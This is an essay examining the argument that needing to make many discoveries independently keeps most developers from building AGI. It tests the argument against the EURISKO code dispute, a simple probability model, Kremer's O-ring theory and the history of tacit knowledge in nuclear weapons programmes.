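# Independent discovery as a barrier to building AGI

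## What the argument says and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can. Several large technology companies are trying to build it, and some researchers think a careless attempt could kill everyone. Those researchers have long argued about how much harm it does to share an idea that might bring AGI closer. One answer is that sharing usually does little harm, because most people who hear the idea could not build AGI even with it. They would still have to make too many other discoveries themselves.

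The word "general" distinguishes AGI from software that does one job. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on how AGI might arrive, explains the difference by comparing AGIs to people. Groups of humans start businesses and travel to the moon without another intelligence assigning them tasks, and AGIs would likewise carry out ambitious projects without human help.

The case for catastrophe does not depend on anyone having bad intentions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AGI for more than twenty years, gives two of the main reasons in *AGI Ruin*. The first is that AI is not limited to human ability. The game-playing program AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. The second is that the first failure with a really dangerous system would be fatal, so nobody could learn from it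 and try again. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that in late 2002 he looked back at the AGI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised that the risk he had been willing to run would have killed him. Many people in AI reject this view. The independent-discovery argument assumes the danger is real and concerns who could bring it about.

According to the argument, a developer (any person, company or state trying to build an AI system) needs many separate ideas, methods and skills, here called pieces, to build AGI. Some pieces are in textbooks and others are for sale, but some are still secret or unknown, and no one will give a developer all of those. Whoever builds AGI must therefore find a substantial fraction of the missing pieces alone, which very few developers can do. One more idea from outside leaves the other developers about as far from AGI as before. The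 dangerous developers are the few who could make most of the discoveries anyway, and they would probably have found the idea themselves eventually.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in quite this form. It is a reconstruction from remarks in essays and forum threads, mostly written between 2008 and 2010. The "substantial fraction" step has no known author.

In this argument, independent discovery means working out a piece oneself rather than getting it from someone else. Everything a developer gets from others is outside help, whether it is publications, code, a model's trained parameters, experienced staff, stolen secrets or work done by someone else's AI. A developer's independent share is the fraction of the pieces it could discover alone, so the term is only clear if the set of pieces is specified. If all pieces are counted, every developer's share is tiny, since no AI laboratory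 invented calculus or the transistor. The argument only makes sense for pieces that are not yet public. Each publication leaves fewer of those to find, so it slightly lowers the barrier, even when someone has cited the barrier to defend publishing.

### Whether a developer can succeed, and what one idea changes

The argument infers that if a developer cannot build AGI alone, one more disclosed idea will hardly change its prospects. This often holds. A student who lacks two hundred pieces and reads about one of them still lacks a hundred and ninety-nine. But a company that has everything except a single method, and employs nobody who could work it out, also cannot build AGI alone, and one paper describing that method would let it do so. The argument therefore needs a further assumption, that developers who cannot finish by themselves mostly lack many pieces.

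The same distinction matters for the strongest developers. A laboratory that would have found the idea itself in six months reaches AGI either way, but the disclosure gets it there sooner. If other people needed those six months to work out how to make the system safe, the disclosure does harm even though it doesn't change who can build AGI.

A published idea also reaches every developer at once, and each can share its own work on the idea. Yudkowsky strongly emphasized this in the essay that comes closest to being the argument's source.

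### Ordinary scientists and the mob

Yudkowsky's *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008) describes the people he had met at AGI conferences. One of them headed a funded AGI project at a major corporation and had lots of computing power and better academic credentials than Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky learned over lunch that the man was a creationist. He thought that nobody so wrong about where minds came from could understand them well enough to build one, and concluded that people didn't have to pass any test before starting an AGI project. He considered the typical attendee an above-average scientist, better than those at an ordinary AI conference but not as good as John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, or Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google. Yudkowsky attributed this to selection, arguing that people of Norvig's calibre knew what they could not do and made their careers in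 mainstream AI, while AGI attracted people who didn't grasp how difficult it was.

Yudkowsky wrote that these researchers were "not even dangerous, as individuals", which is most of the independent-discovery argument's conclusion about who is dangerous. But he went on to say that the mob of them *was* dangerous, because its members could learn from each other's partial successes and accumulate tricks that worked. He compared this with natural selection, which produced human intelligence without any understanding, by keeping its lucky successes and compounding them. A community that did the same might also produce an AGI, and would have about as much control over the result. The essay therefore supports the claim that most developers could not build AGI alone, but undermines the claim that telling them things is safe, since sharing is how such a group would get there. *Is the cat out of the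 bag*, a later essay, extends the comparison with evolution to developers without such a community. If computing keeps getting cheaper, almost anyone might eventually blunder into AGI by running a crude imitation of evolution on a huge scale.

The 2008 essay is weak evidence about competence. Yudkowsky was reporting impressions from conferences and personal websites, and he says that people struggle to distinguish levels of ability above their own. He made exceptions for a few individuals. He also allowed that a breakthrough might bring researchers like Norvig back into the field, and something like that has since happened. Companies that employ many of the best machine learning researchers now say they aim to build AGI, so his description no longer fits the leading developers, though it may well still fit many of the others.

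One commenter under the essay doubted that genius was the bottleneck. The commenter argued that most useful innovation comes from gradually improving existing products, and that fifty people just able to get a master's degree in chemistry are worth more for this than one person of Yudkowsky's intelligence. The commenter guessed that AGI might grow out of small improvements to something like Google search, with no precise theory behind it. Another reader answered that the best programmers and mathematicians could easily be fifty times as productive as the weakest. That may be true of individuals, but it doesn't refute the first commenter's point about gradual improvement. Companies have since improved their chatbots release by release, with little theory, which looks much more like the commenter's guess than Yudkowsky's picture. If progress comes this way, the amount of work required keeps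 small developers out at least as much as a shortage of brilliance does.

In January 2010 Yudkowsky put the competence claim more bluntly. He said that AGI needed years of work by several geniuses, and that this was why dabblers had not already killed everyone. He judged Ben Goertzel, a researcher with his own AGI project, to be harmless through "perceived impotence". That judgement is only as reliable as Yudkowsky's ability to judge other people's competence. The inference from survival is weak because the dabblers would also have failed if AGI was out of reach for everybody in 2010, geniuses included. A commenter on *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, had already offered a half-serious explanation of the same facts. The commenter suggested that the readers are dead in the worlds where AI did not stagnate, so only people in the lucky worlds can draw conclusions.

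### The EURISKO dispute

That post had started the most concrete dispute of the period. EURISKO was a program by Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University. It searched for promising ideas using rules of thumb called heuristics, and it could apply these heuristics to each other to find new ones, so in a limited sense it improved itself. It became famous through Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer With a Mind of Its Own* reports that the program easily won the 1981 tournament with some help from Lenat, who said he had never played the game. According to LessWrong's reference entry, the organisers changed the rules a week before the next year's tournament, and the program came up with a new fleet that won again.

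Lenat did not release the source code. In *Re: EURISKO?*, Yudkowsky (1999) told a mailing list that he had emailed Lenat and received no response, and that he did not have Lenat's 1983 article either. Ten years later the LessWrong post invited the forum's programmers to write an open-source version. Its author thought it laughable that nobody had reproduced a supposed breakthrough from around 1980, and wondered whether it had been an illusion.

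Yudkowsky objected that this was "a road that does not lead to Friendly AI, only to AGI", and said he was glad that the code was still unpublished. Friendly AI was his name for AGI that is reliably good for people. He argued that such a system would have to modify itself precisely, so its makers would need a precise theory of intelligence. In his view, EURISKO's method was to throw together whatever worked, and anyone who took that method far enough would end in disaster. He did not say that EURISKO itself had gone far enough. When someone asked whether he really thought it was so close, he replied that he did not know how many improvements it would take.

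The proposer soon told him that he could stop worrying for the moment. Another reader, Richard Kennaway, had put Lenat's detailed papers online, and the proposer had spent half an hour searching them for the program's main loop, the cycle of steps it repeats as it runs, but couldn't make it out. Rebuilding EURISKO from these descriptions, he said, would be "a big creative endeavor". The independent-discovery argument applies here because anyone who wanted the program would still have to invent much of it, even with the papers available.

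The complaint was slightly unfair to the papers. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) does describe three nested loops. The outermost chooses a topic, such as number theory, and stays with it for minutes or occasionally days. Within the topic the program chooses a task, such as finding examples of prime palindromes, and within the task it chooses a relevant heuristic and follows it. But the description is in prose, and much of the difficulty was in representing the heuristics. When Lenat applied ordinary programming operations to them, he almost always got useless rules. Small changes usually produced something meaningful only after he designed a new language that spread each heuristic over dozens of labelled slots. A reader would have had to rebuild that language and then write rules in it.

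How much a reader must rediscover also depends on how much the writer chose to include. Lenat wrote his doctoral thesis about an earlier program, AM, which rediscovered mathematical concepts. A later commenter in the LessWrong thread, who was reimplementing AM for a school project, found the thesis largely sufficient but could find no equally precise account of EURISKO.

Others in the thread worried about routes that need no such reconstruction. One suggested that a team might, perhaps tomorrow, combine existing methods in just the right way and get a sudden jump in ability. Yudkowsky explained that he avoided pointing out dangerous paths because there were "plenty of idiots to take it as an instruction manual". This seems inconsistent with his view that the individuals were harmless, unless he was thinking of the mob, in which a person who could never build AGI can still contribute a step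 towards it.

The code turned up after Lenat died in August 2023. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes searching that November for the AM file names given in Lenat's thesis. The search led to SAILDART, a public archive of old Stanford files, which held EURISKO's code among Lenat's other work. A password had protected the code during his lifetime. Another programmer then got EURISKO running "with almost no changes", and seveno4's code repository, *EURISKO*, gives instructions for starting it with a handful of commands.

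Decades of published descriptions had produced no known working copy, whereas the code itself ran after little more than a move to a different machine. This contrast is good evidence that the form of outside help matters, since someone who has the code can skip discoveries that a reader of an article about it would still have to make. It is much weaker evidence that the barrier is high, because hardly anyone had tried to overcome it. The 2009 post itself says that nobody had seriously attempted to confirm Lenat's results.

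The quiet aftermath of the release also does not show that disclosure is harmless. EURISKO was a modest program. Lenat reported that its attempts to modify its own control code had "always resulted in bugs", and someone had to enter many new concepts and starting heuristics for each subject it worked on. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* (2013) suggests that even the tournament victories reflected Traveller more than EURISKO, because fleet composition largely settled the battles and a computer could find a winning fleet by simulating many games. A commenter there recalled that Lenat had claimed 60 per cent of the credit for himself. EURISKO was many pieces short of AGI, so giving it away could not show what would happen if a developer who was one piece short received that piece.

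## The argument as a simple model

Suppose that AGI needs N pieces, none of them public yet, and that a developer has the same probability q of finding each one alone within some period, say ten years. If finding one piece has no bearing on finding another, the developer finds all N with probability q^N, which is q multiplied by itself N times. If somebody discloses one piece, N − 1 remain and the chance rises to q^(N−1). On average the developer's independent share, as a fraction of the pieces not yet public, is simply q. With twenty pieces the results are:

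| Chance of finding each piece (q) | Chance of AGI without help | Chance with one piece disclosed | Added chance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.0001 |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 12.2% | 13.5% | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 81.8% | 82.6% | 0.8 |

A developer with a probability q = 0.5 of finding each piece has about one chance in a million of finding them all, and telling it one piece raises that to about two in a million. At q = 0.9, the same disclosure adds more than a percentage point, although the proportional increase is much smaller. The added chance is greatest at q = 0.95 and shrinks as q rises further.

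Disclosing a piece changes the outcome only when the developer would have found the other nineteen and missed this one. That is unlikely for a weak developer, who would almost never find the other nineteen, and for a very strong one, who would almost never miss this one. The probability is q^(N−1) × (1 − q), which is largest at q = (N − 1)/N, where a developer misses one piece on average. Disclosure therefore adds the most danger when a developer can already find nearly all the pieces independently.

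These figures assume that whoever discloses the piece does not know where the developer will get stuck. Disclosure helps much more if the developer can ask for one piece it is missing. A developer at q = 0.95 has a 38% chance of ending up exactly one piece short, so being able to ask for that piece would raise its chance of AGI from 36% to 74%. At q = 0.5, the same help would raise the chance only from one in a million to about twenty in a million.

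### Kremer's O-ring theory

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) used a similar formula to explain how small differences in workers' skill could lead to huge differences in income between countries. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. In the formula, a product takes n tasks, and each worker's q is the average share of the product's full value that remains after they do one task. Expected output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together, so halving q in two tasks cuts expected output by 75%. The model assumes that mistakes are independent and that a firm cannot replace one skilled worker with two less skilled ones.

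In Kremer's model, a better worker in one task is worth more when the other tasks go well, so the firms with the best staff bid the most for the next skilled worker, and skilled workers end up in the same firms. For the same reason, a disclosed piece is worth most to a developer who finds nearly all the others. If AI researchers also sort themselves by skill, a laboratory that finds one difficult piece is probably good at finding others too. The q^N formula ignores this possibility.

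Failure does less damage in discovery than in production, though. In Kremer's model, workers can spoil any unit, even after making many correctly. A developer needs to find each piece only once, can try again after a failure, and keeps what it has found.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) note in *O-Ring Automation* that when a machine takes over one task, the worker can put the freed time into the remaining tasks. A developer who reads about a piece can likewise reassign the people who were looking for it. Suppose that doubling the effort on a piece squares the chance of missing it, and that a developer at q = 0.9 spreads the freed effort evenly over the other nineteen pieces. Its chance of AGI then rises from 12% to about 17%, instead of the 13.5% that simple multiplication gives without reassignment.

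### Nineteen pieces out of twenty

In the q^N model, a developer with nineteen of the twenty pieces has nothing, whereas Kremer notes that clothes with slight flaws still sell at half price. Yudkowsky defended something close to this all-or-nothing view in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* had argued that slightly weaker AI would change the economy a great deal before the most powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky objected that an earlier system with "19 out of 20 critical insights" would not therefore have 95% of the later system's intelligence. He asked where to find a cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin, used all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Christiano answered that Yudkowsky's views, so far as they implied any predictions about 2015 to 2020,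 had been more wrong than right.

Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about how suddenly AI would improve, but their disagreement also matters for disclosure. If Yudkowsky is right, the last missing piece supplies most of the ability at once, so a developer who lacks several pieces is safer than it looks and a developer who lacks one is much more dangerous. If Christiano is right, each disclosure makes less difference, but the developers who fail to build AGI in the model aren't harmless, because some of them would have a system only a little weaker.

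Yudkowsky also mentioned AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. He supposed that its many pieces had precedents around the field, but thought that only DeepMind knew how to combine them into something so complicated. If so, skill at combining pieces is itself a piece, and other developers can lack it even when all the other pieces are public.

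### How many pieces are still missing

How hard it is for a developer to find a "substantial fraction" of the missing pieces alone depends on how many are missing. If eighteen of the twenty pieces are public, a developer with q = 0.5 has to find only two and has a 25% chance. A developer with the same q that has to find all twenty has about one chance in a million, even though each would find half of its missing pieces on average. To have a 10% chance of AGI, a developer needs a q of 0.89 when twenty pieces are missing, 0.63 when five are missing and 0.32 when two are.

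At q = 0.5, each disclosure doubles the chance. The first ten raise it to just under 0.1%, and the next eight raise it to 25%. Someone who judged the early publications one at a time would have found each harmless, and would have been right about its immediate effect.

The pieces are also unlikely to be equally hard. Suppose a developer has a 0.99 chance of finding each of nineteen pieces and a 0.01 chance of finding the last. Its chance of building AGI is 0.8%. Publishing the hard piece would raise that to 83%, while publishing an easy one would barely change it. The developer's average q is 0.94, and if all twenty pieces had that q, its chance would be 30%. The average can therefore badly mislead anyone estimating how close a developer is to AGI.

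Publication also reaches every developer at once. If ten thousand developers each have a one-in-a-million chance of building AGI, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1%. Publishing one piece raises it to about 2%. That one-point increase is more than half the largest increase the piece could give any single developer, so many very weak developers together can matter nearly as much as one strong developer.

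However, this sum is extremely sensitive to q. The ten thousand developers together have a chance of about 0.01% at q = 0.4 and 31% at q = 0.6, and nobody can measure a developer's q that precisely. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that when many small chances are added up, slightly overestimating each one can make the total look large.

The developers would also have to fail for different reasons. If they have all read the same papers and are all stuck on the same piece, ten thousand of them are little more likely to succeed than one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a similar pattern in AI systems. When the research organisation METR had AI systems attempt the same task several times, 83% of the sets of attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.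 Ten thousand companies differ more than repeated runs of one AI system do, but they hire from the same universities and read the same literature.

### What counts as a piece

The number twenty is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. Kremer noticed the same problem in restaurants. A waiter can be described as doing one task with a q of 0.97, or as doing three (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the bill) with a q of about 0.99 each. Both descriptions give the same answer because q rises when the task becomes smaller. Splitting each of the twenty pieces in half but mistakenly keeping q at 0.5 would change the result from one chance in a million to one in a trillion.

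Yudkowsky himself has criticised this kind of reasoning in a post on what he calls the Multiple-Stage Fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a probability of 50%, and arrived at about 2%. By the time of the post, Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets put his chance at 74%. Yudkowsky blames such errors partly on people's reluctance to give any stage a very high probability, so that a long enough list makes anything look nearly impossible. He adds that people forget there may be more than one way to reach a goal. But he thinks the main mistake is failing to update, since someone judging the fifth stage should imagine a world in which Trump has already passed the first four.

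This applies to AGI. A developer that has found nineteen difficult pieces is clearly very good at finding them, so its estimated chance of finding the last one should be higher than 50%.

Multiplying the probabilities is still valid when each one takes the earlier successes into account. A reader of *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue about AI risk, made this point in reply to a worked example in which something with a true probability of 90% depends on two dozen conditions. A person who gives each condition 95% gets a total of 29%, and would have to give each one 99.6% to get the right answer. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimates about cryonics Yudkowsky had used as an extreme case, replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps. A commenter added that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method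 all the time. The formula is therefore still valid, but the criticism applies to an estimate that uses a single middling q for all twenty pieces.

There may be no separate pieces to count. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* raises the possibility that the route to AGI will be a long slog, and that people who look back afterwards for the key insights won't find any. The barrier for a small developer would then be the amount of work rather than the ability to make discoveries, and one published idea would do little to lower it.

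### When successes go together or pieces have substitutes

Suppose a developer's q is unknown but equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, so that it averages 0.5. The developer's chance of finding all twenty pieces is then about 6%, compared with one in a million if its q were certainly 0.5. Disclosing one piece adds about 0.7 percentage points to its chance, thousands of times more than it would add if q were certainly 0.5. In the extreme case, where the developer is equally likely to find every piece or none, its chance of AGI is 50% and disclosing one piece makes no difference.

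AI systems' success rates on long tasks show a similar pattern. METR measured how success falls as tasks get longer, defining length as the time humans need. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that each AI system has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate, just as doubling the number of pieces does in the q^N model. This roughly fits METR's data, which Ord took as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks and that failing any one of them can make the whole task fail.

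In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced him that AI systems succeed at very long tasks more often than the simple rule predicts. If a system completes a task half of the time, the simple rule gives it about one chance in a million of completing a task twenty times longer. Hamilton's curve gives about 1.5% with the typical value that Ord reports for AI systems, and about 12% with the value for humans. These percentages are rough because, as Ord points out, another curve fits the data about equally well and gives quite different results for very long tasks.

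One explanation is that some tasks are easier than others. Ord mentioned in his first paper that averaging over easy and hard tasks would make success fall more slowly with length, even if the failure rate within each task were constant. Zhao shows mathematically that a curve of success against length cannot distinguish this from a failure rate that falls during a task. In both cases, developers who raise an average q to the twentieth power will probably get too low a number.

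Longer projects can also make each step harder. In four experiments with two AI models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. A developer looking for twenty pieces at once might do worse on each than a developer looking for two. All of this evidence comes from tasks that have known answers and mostly take a person minutes or hours, so it shows that the q^N formula can be badly wrong, but not how wrong it is for AGI.

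Substitutes also raise the chance. Kremer's example is a plane with a backup pilot, where one person's failure no longer ruins the flight. If each of the twenty pieces has two alternative versions, and a developer with q = 0.5 needs only one version of each, its chance of AGI rises from one in a million to 0.3%. If any fifteen of the twenty pieces are enough, its chance is 2.1%, and disclosing one piece raises that to 3.2%. This increase is over ten thousand times as large as the increase from disclosing one piece when all twenty are essential.

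### When a disclosure only saves time

For a developer with a q of 1, a disclosure can only make AGI arrive sooner. The time saved depends on how the developer organises the work. If each piece takes a year on average and the developer must find all twenty in order, AGI takes twenty years and a disclosed piece saves one year.

Suppose instead that twenty teams each look for one piece at the same time, and that each team has the same chance of success every day, again taking a year on average. The last piece arrives after about 3.6 years. Disclosing the piece that would have come last saves an average of a year, but disclosing a piece chosen at random saves only about 18 days, because the developer usually still has to wait for another piece.

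More time also helps weak developers, because q increases with the length of the period. If a developer has a 50% chance of finding a piece in ten years and keeps working at the same rate, it has a 75% chance in twenty years. Its chance of finding all twenty pieces rises from one in a million to 0.3%. A claim that a developer cannot build AGI therefore needs to specify a date.

### Failure as a sign of low ability

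On the causal reading of the argument, disclosing a piece helps a developer little because the developer must still find the rest. On the diagnostic reading, a developer's failure to find a piece is evidence that the developer is weak and will probably fail to find other pieces too.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 developers are strong. Each strong developer has an 80% chance of finding a certain piece, and each of the others has a 5% chance. On average, 80 of the 100 strong developers and 495 of the 9,900 others find it. Someone who finds the piece therefore has about a 14% chance of being strong (80 out of 575), while someone who fails has about a 0.2% chance (20 out of 9,425).

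Suppose somebody tells the piece to a developer who failed to find it. That developer now has nineteen pieces left to find, as does a developer who found the piece alone, so on the causal reading they are equally likely to find the rest. But the developer who found it alone is about 65 times as likely to be strong, and in this example only strong developers have any real chance of finding the other nineteen.

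Publication ends this test. Every reader now has the piece, whether they are strong or weak, so having it is no longer evidence of ability. The chance that a new developer using it is strong goes back to 1%. Failures observed before publication still count as evidence.

Yudkowsky describes a test like this in *AGI Ruin*, but he applies it to people trying to make AI safe, not to AGI developers. He writes that reading the document "cannot make somebody a core alignment researcher", because what matters is the ability to write it from scratch without prompting. Nobody else had done so before he published it, and he takes this as a sign that nobody else could. He allows that someone might have known it all but been unable to write it up clearly.

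The same doubt applies even more strongly to AI laboratories. A laboratory that has published nothing about a piece may have found it and kept it secret, or may never have looked for it. If only half of the developers in the example look for the piece, silence lowers the chance that a developer is strong to 0.6% instead of 0.2%. If strong developers hide most of what they find, silence is even weaker evidence that a developer is not strong.

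A correct diagnosis also doesn't make publication safe. Nearly all of the 9,425 developers who missed the piece are weak, but twenty are strong, and publication reaches them too. If AGI needs twenty such pieces and developers work independently, publishing one raises the chance that some developer has all twenty from 69% to 77%. Nearly all of that increase comes from strong developers who would otherwise have missed the piece.

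### The assumptions behind the argument

The conclusion that one more disclosed piece does little harm depends on several assumptions about the world:

- A developer who reads about a piece can use it. If this is false, disclosure is safer than the model implies, because readers may lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by practice or from each other.
- Few developers have a high q. If separate teams often make the same discovery at about the same time, many developers could find a given piece, and keeping it secret mostly delays them.
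- Many pieces are still missing, and outside help supplies them one at a time. A ready-made part that contains ten pieces would take ten off the count at once.
- Somebody has to discover each piece deliberately. A developer that reached AGI by large-scale search or by accident could skip discoveries that the model treats as essential.
- A developer's q depends on the ability of its own people. An AI system that can do research could raise q for everyone who has access to it.
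- Disclosure matters mainly by changing who can build AGI, and not by shortening the time left for safety work.

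## Why written knowledge is often not enough

The q^N model assumes that once a piece is disclosed, the developer has it. In practice, people often read about a method and cannot make it work. This does little to reduce the harm of disclosure if only the weakest developers fail, because they were unlikely to build AGI anyway.

### Absorptive capacity

Absorptive capacity is the ability to recognise, understand and use knowledge from outside. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) introduced the term for companies in *Absorptive Capacity* and argued that this ability depends mostly on what a company's people already know. Someone needs some knowledge of the field to notice that a new result matters. The company then has to understand the result well enough to relate it to its own projects, and finally turn it into something that works. A company can fail at any of these steps even though the result is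 free to read.

In one psychology experiment, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Other studies found that firms doing their own research were better at using research done elsewhere. A firm's research therefore produces its own discoveries and also builds its ability to use other people's, so a firm that stays out of a field early on may find it hard to enter later.

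Hiring one person to read all the papers doesn't solve the problem. Cohen and Levinthal call such a person a gatekeeper, and point out that colleagues also need enough background to follow the gatekeeper's explanations. When a field is changing quickly, it may also be unclear which colleague needs a given result, so Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing many people to outside ideas.

They also thought that learning an existing idea and solving a new problem were nearly the same ability. If so, developers who could not discover a piece will often be unable to use it after reading about it. Suppose a developer with q = 0.5 ends up with a working version of a disclosed piece 60% of the time, and a developer with q = 0.95 does 99% of the time. With twenty pieces missing, the weak developer gets only a fifth of the benefit that the simple model predicts. The strong one gets four fifths, so its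 chance of building AGI rises by 1.5 percentage points instead of 1.9. These success rates are invented, but any rates with the same pattern would greatly reduce the combined danger from thousands of weak developers and leave the danger from strong ones almost unchanged.

### What the instructions leave out

Some of the knowledge a reader lacks is tacit, which makes it hard to pass on in writing. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can ride a bicycle, but hardly anyone could teach a child to do it with a list of instructions.

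The historian Michael Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives an example from physics. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, and published many papers about it, but other laboratories often could not build a cyclotron without one of Lawrence's students. When Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, decided to build one in Washington, he brought in someone from Berkeley to make sure it worked.

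*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes a definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into words and that perhaps nobody can. The paper's own example is know-how that could have been written down but had not been. Iranian engineers had plenty of information about how to build centrifuges for enriching uranium, but many of their machines destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually traced the fault to a small habit of the technicians who assembled the parts. One sentence in a manual would have saved them a number of machines and probably weeks of work.

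Other know-how is hard to write down even when an expert tries. An American weapons designer told two sociologists that he had tried to put all of his working knowledge into a secret textbook and had failed because it was "too dynamic". A reader can use trial and error or one careless remark to recover know-how that an expert could have written down but didn't. Learning the kind that is hard to write down usually takes years of work beside someone who has it.

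Machines can also take over a skill. Dennis describes how laboratories at first needed a technician with "golden hands" to carry out the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, but now buy a machine and learn to operate it. Tacit knowledge therefore tends to become less of a barrier as a technology matures, even if nobody publishes anything new.

### What later nuclear programmes had to learn again

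The most detailed study of this question is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) by MacKenzie and Spinardi, the sociologists who heard about the failed textbook. It combines interviews at the American laboratories of Los Alamos and Livermore with the history of how the bomb spread. MacKenzie's essay collection *Knowing Machines* includes a full account of the work.

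In 1942 many physicists expected designing the atomic bomb to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, warned a colleague not to join Los Alamos because the rest of the work would be obvious once there was enough nuclear material. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory called for 43 people, including secretaries. By early 1943 a physicist could explain the basic idea of the bomb to new recruits in five lectures. Turning that idea into a working weapon took until the summer of 1945 and a technical staff of about 3,000, and much of the unexpected work was engineering.

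Later programmes started with far more information, and all of those whose dates are known seem to have taken longer than the original. The dates for the first five are:

| Programme | Start | First test | Help with the design from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
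| France | 1955 | 1960 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Very little, from Soviet advisers |

The Soviet Union tried to copy the American bomb from documents alone. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had supplied a diagram and a detailed description. When Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, asked for 70 people, officials questioned why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that his scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments, so the stolen information hardly reduced the experimental work. It did give them the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had.

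Britain had people as well as documents. Its scientists had worked in many parts of Los Alamos, and after the Americans ended the collaboration in 1946, they helped write a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the laboratory's work. But none of them had seen all of that work, and they knew what a finished part should be like without knowing how to make it. The British had set out to make an exact copy but ended up changing the design. An early plan for the whole British atomic research establishment allowed for fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952, the programme had more than 5,000, apart from industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon.

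These cases show that a full description did not let its readers skip most of the work. They are much weaker evidence of how long missing know-how delays a programme. France took about as long without copying anything as Britain took with its manual and its veterans. The help might have been worth little, or, just as plausibly, something else might have determined how long the work took. Every programme in the table also had to produce its own nuclear material, a far larger job than the design, and the countries differed in money and urgency. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore refuse to say how many months or years the design itself takes.

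The problem of materials does not arise for Livermore, founded in 1952 as the second American weapons laboratory, because it could draw on the national stock. It also had access to the records of Los Alamos. Its first two tests failed, one of them leaving the test tower standing. Dennis sees this as a clear sign that Livermore's staff lacked tacit knowledge. However, the laboratory had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so the failures may only show that new designs are difficult. The first tests of the foreign programmes all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept as evidence against a strong version of their view.

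Two later programmes also had modern equipment. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan a proven design, but Pakistan still needed several years to master it. Iraq had plenty of money, searched the open literature thoroughly and bought much of its equipment from Western companies, but it had no weapon when the Gulf War ended its programme in 1991. Analysts considered a shortage of skilled people the programme's main weakness, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 and several blocked purchases had also held it back.

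Such people were scarce because, according to the designers interviewed, a newcomer with the right physics degree took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. They used computer programs of up to a million lines but did not trust them without experienced judgement, because the programs were approximations that the designers had adjusted to match past tests.

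Some of the designers had a motive for saying that judgement comes from testing, because a ban on nuclear testing was under discussion and this was an argument against it. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that even laboratory staff who supported the ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons with small margins for error. Most countries start with a simple design, which needs less judgement.

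Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" and will rarely stop a determined state. A programme without it fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer. If the same is true of AGI, many developers who lack the tacit knowledge to use a disclosed piece would eventually manage to use it. The delay could still be valuable if other people used the time to make AI safer.

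### Could the bomb be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that much of the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons would disappear if design work stopped and the last designers retired without training successors. This contradicts the common claim that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons because the knowledge will always exist. A state that later found all the documents would have to repeat much of the original work, and other countries might notice before it finished.

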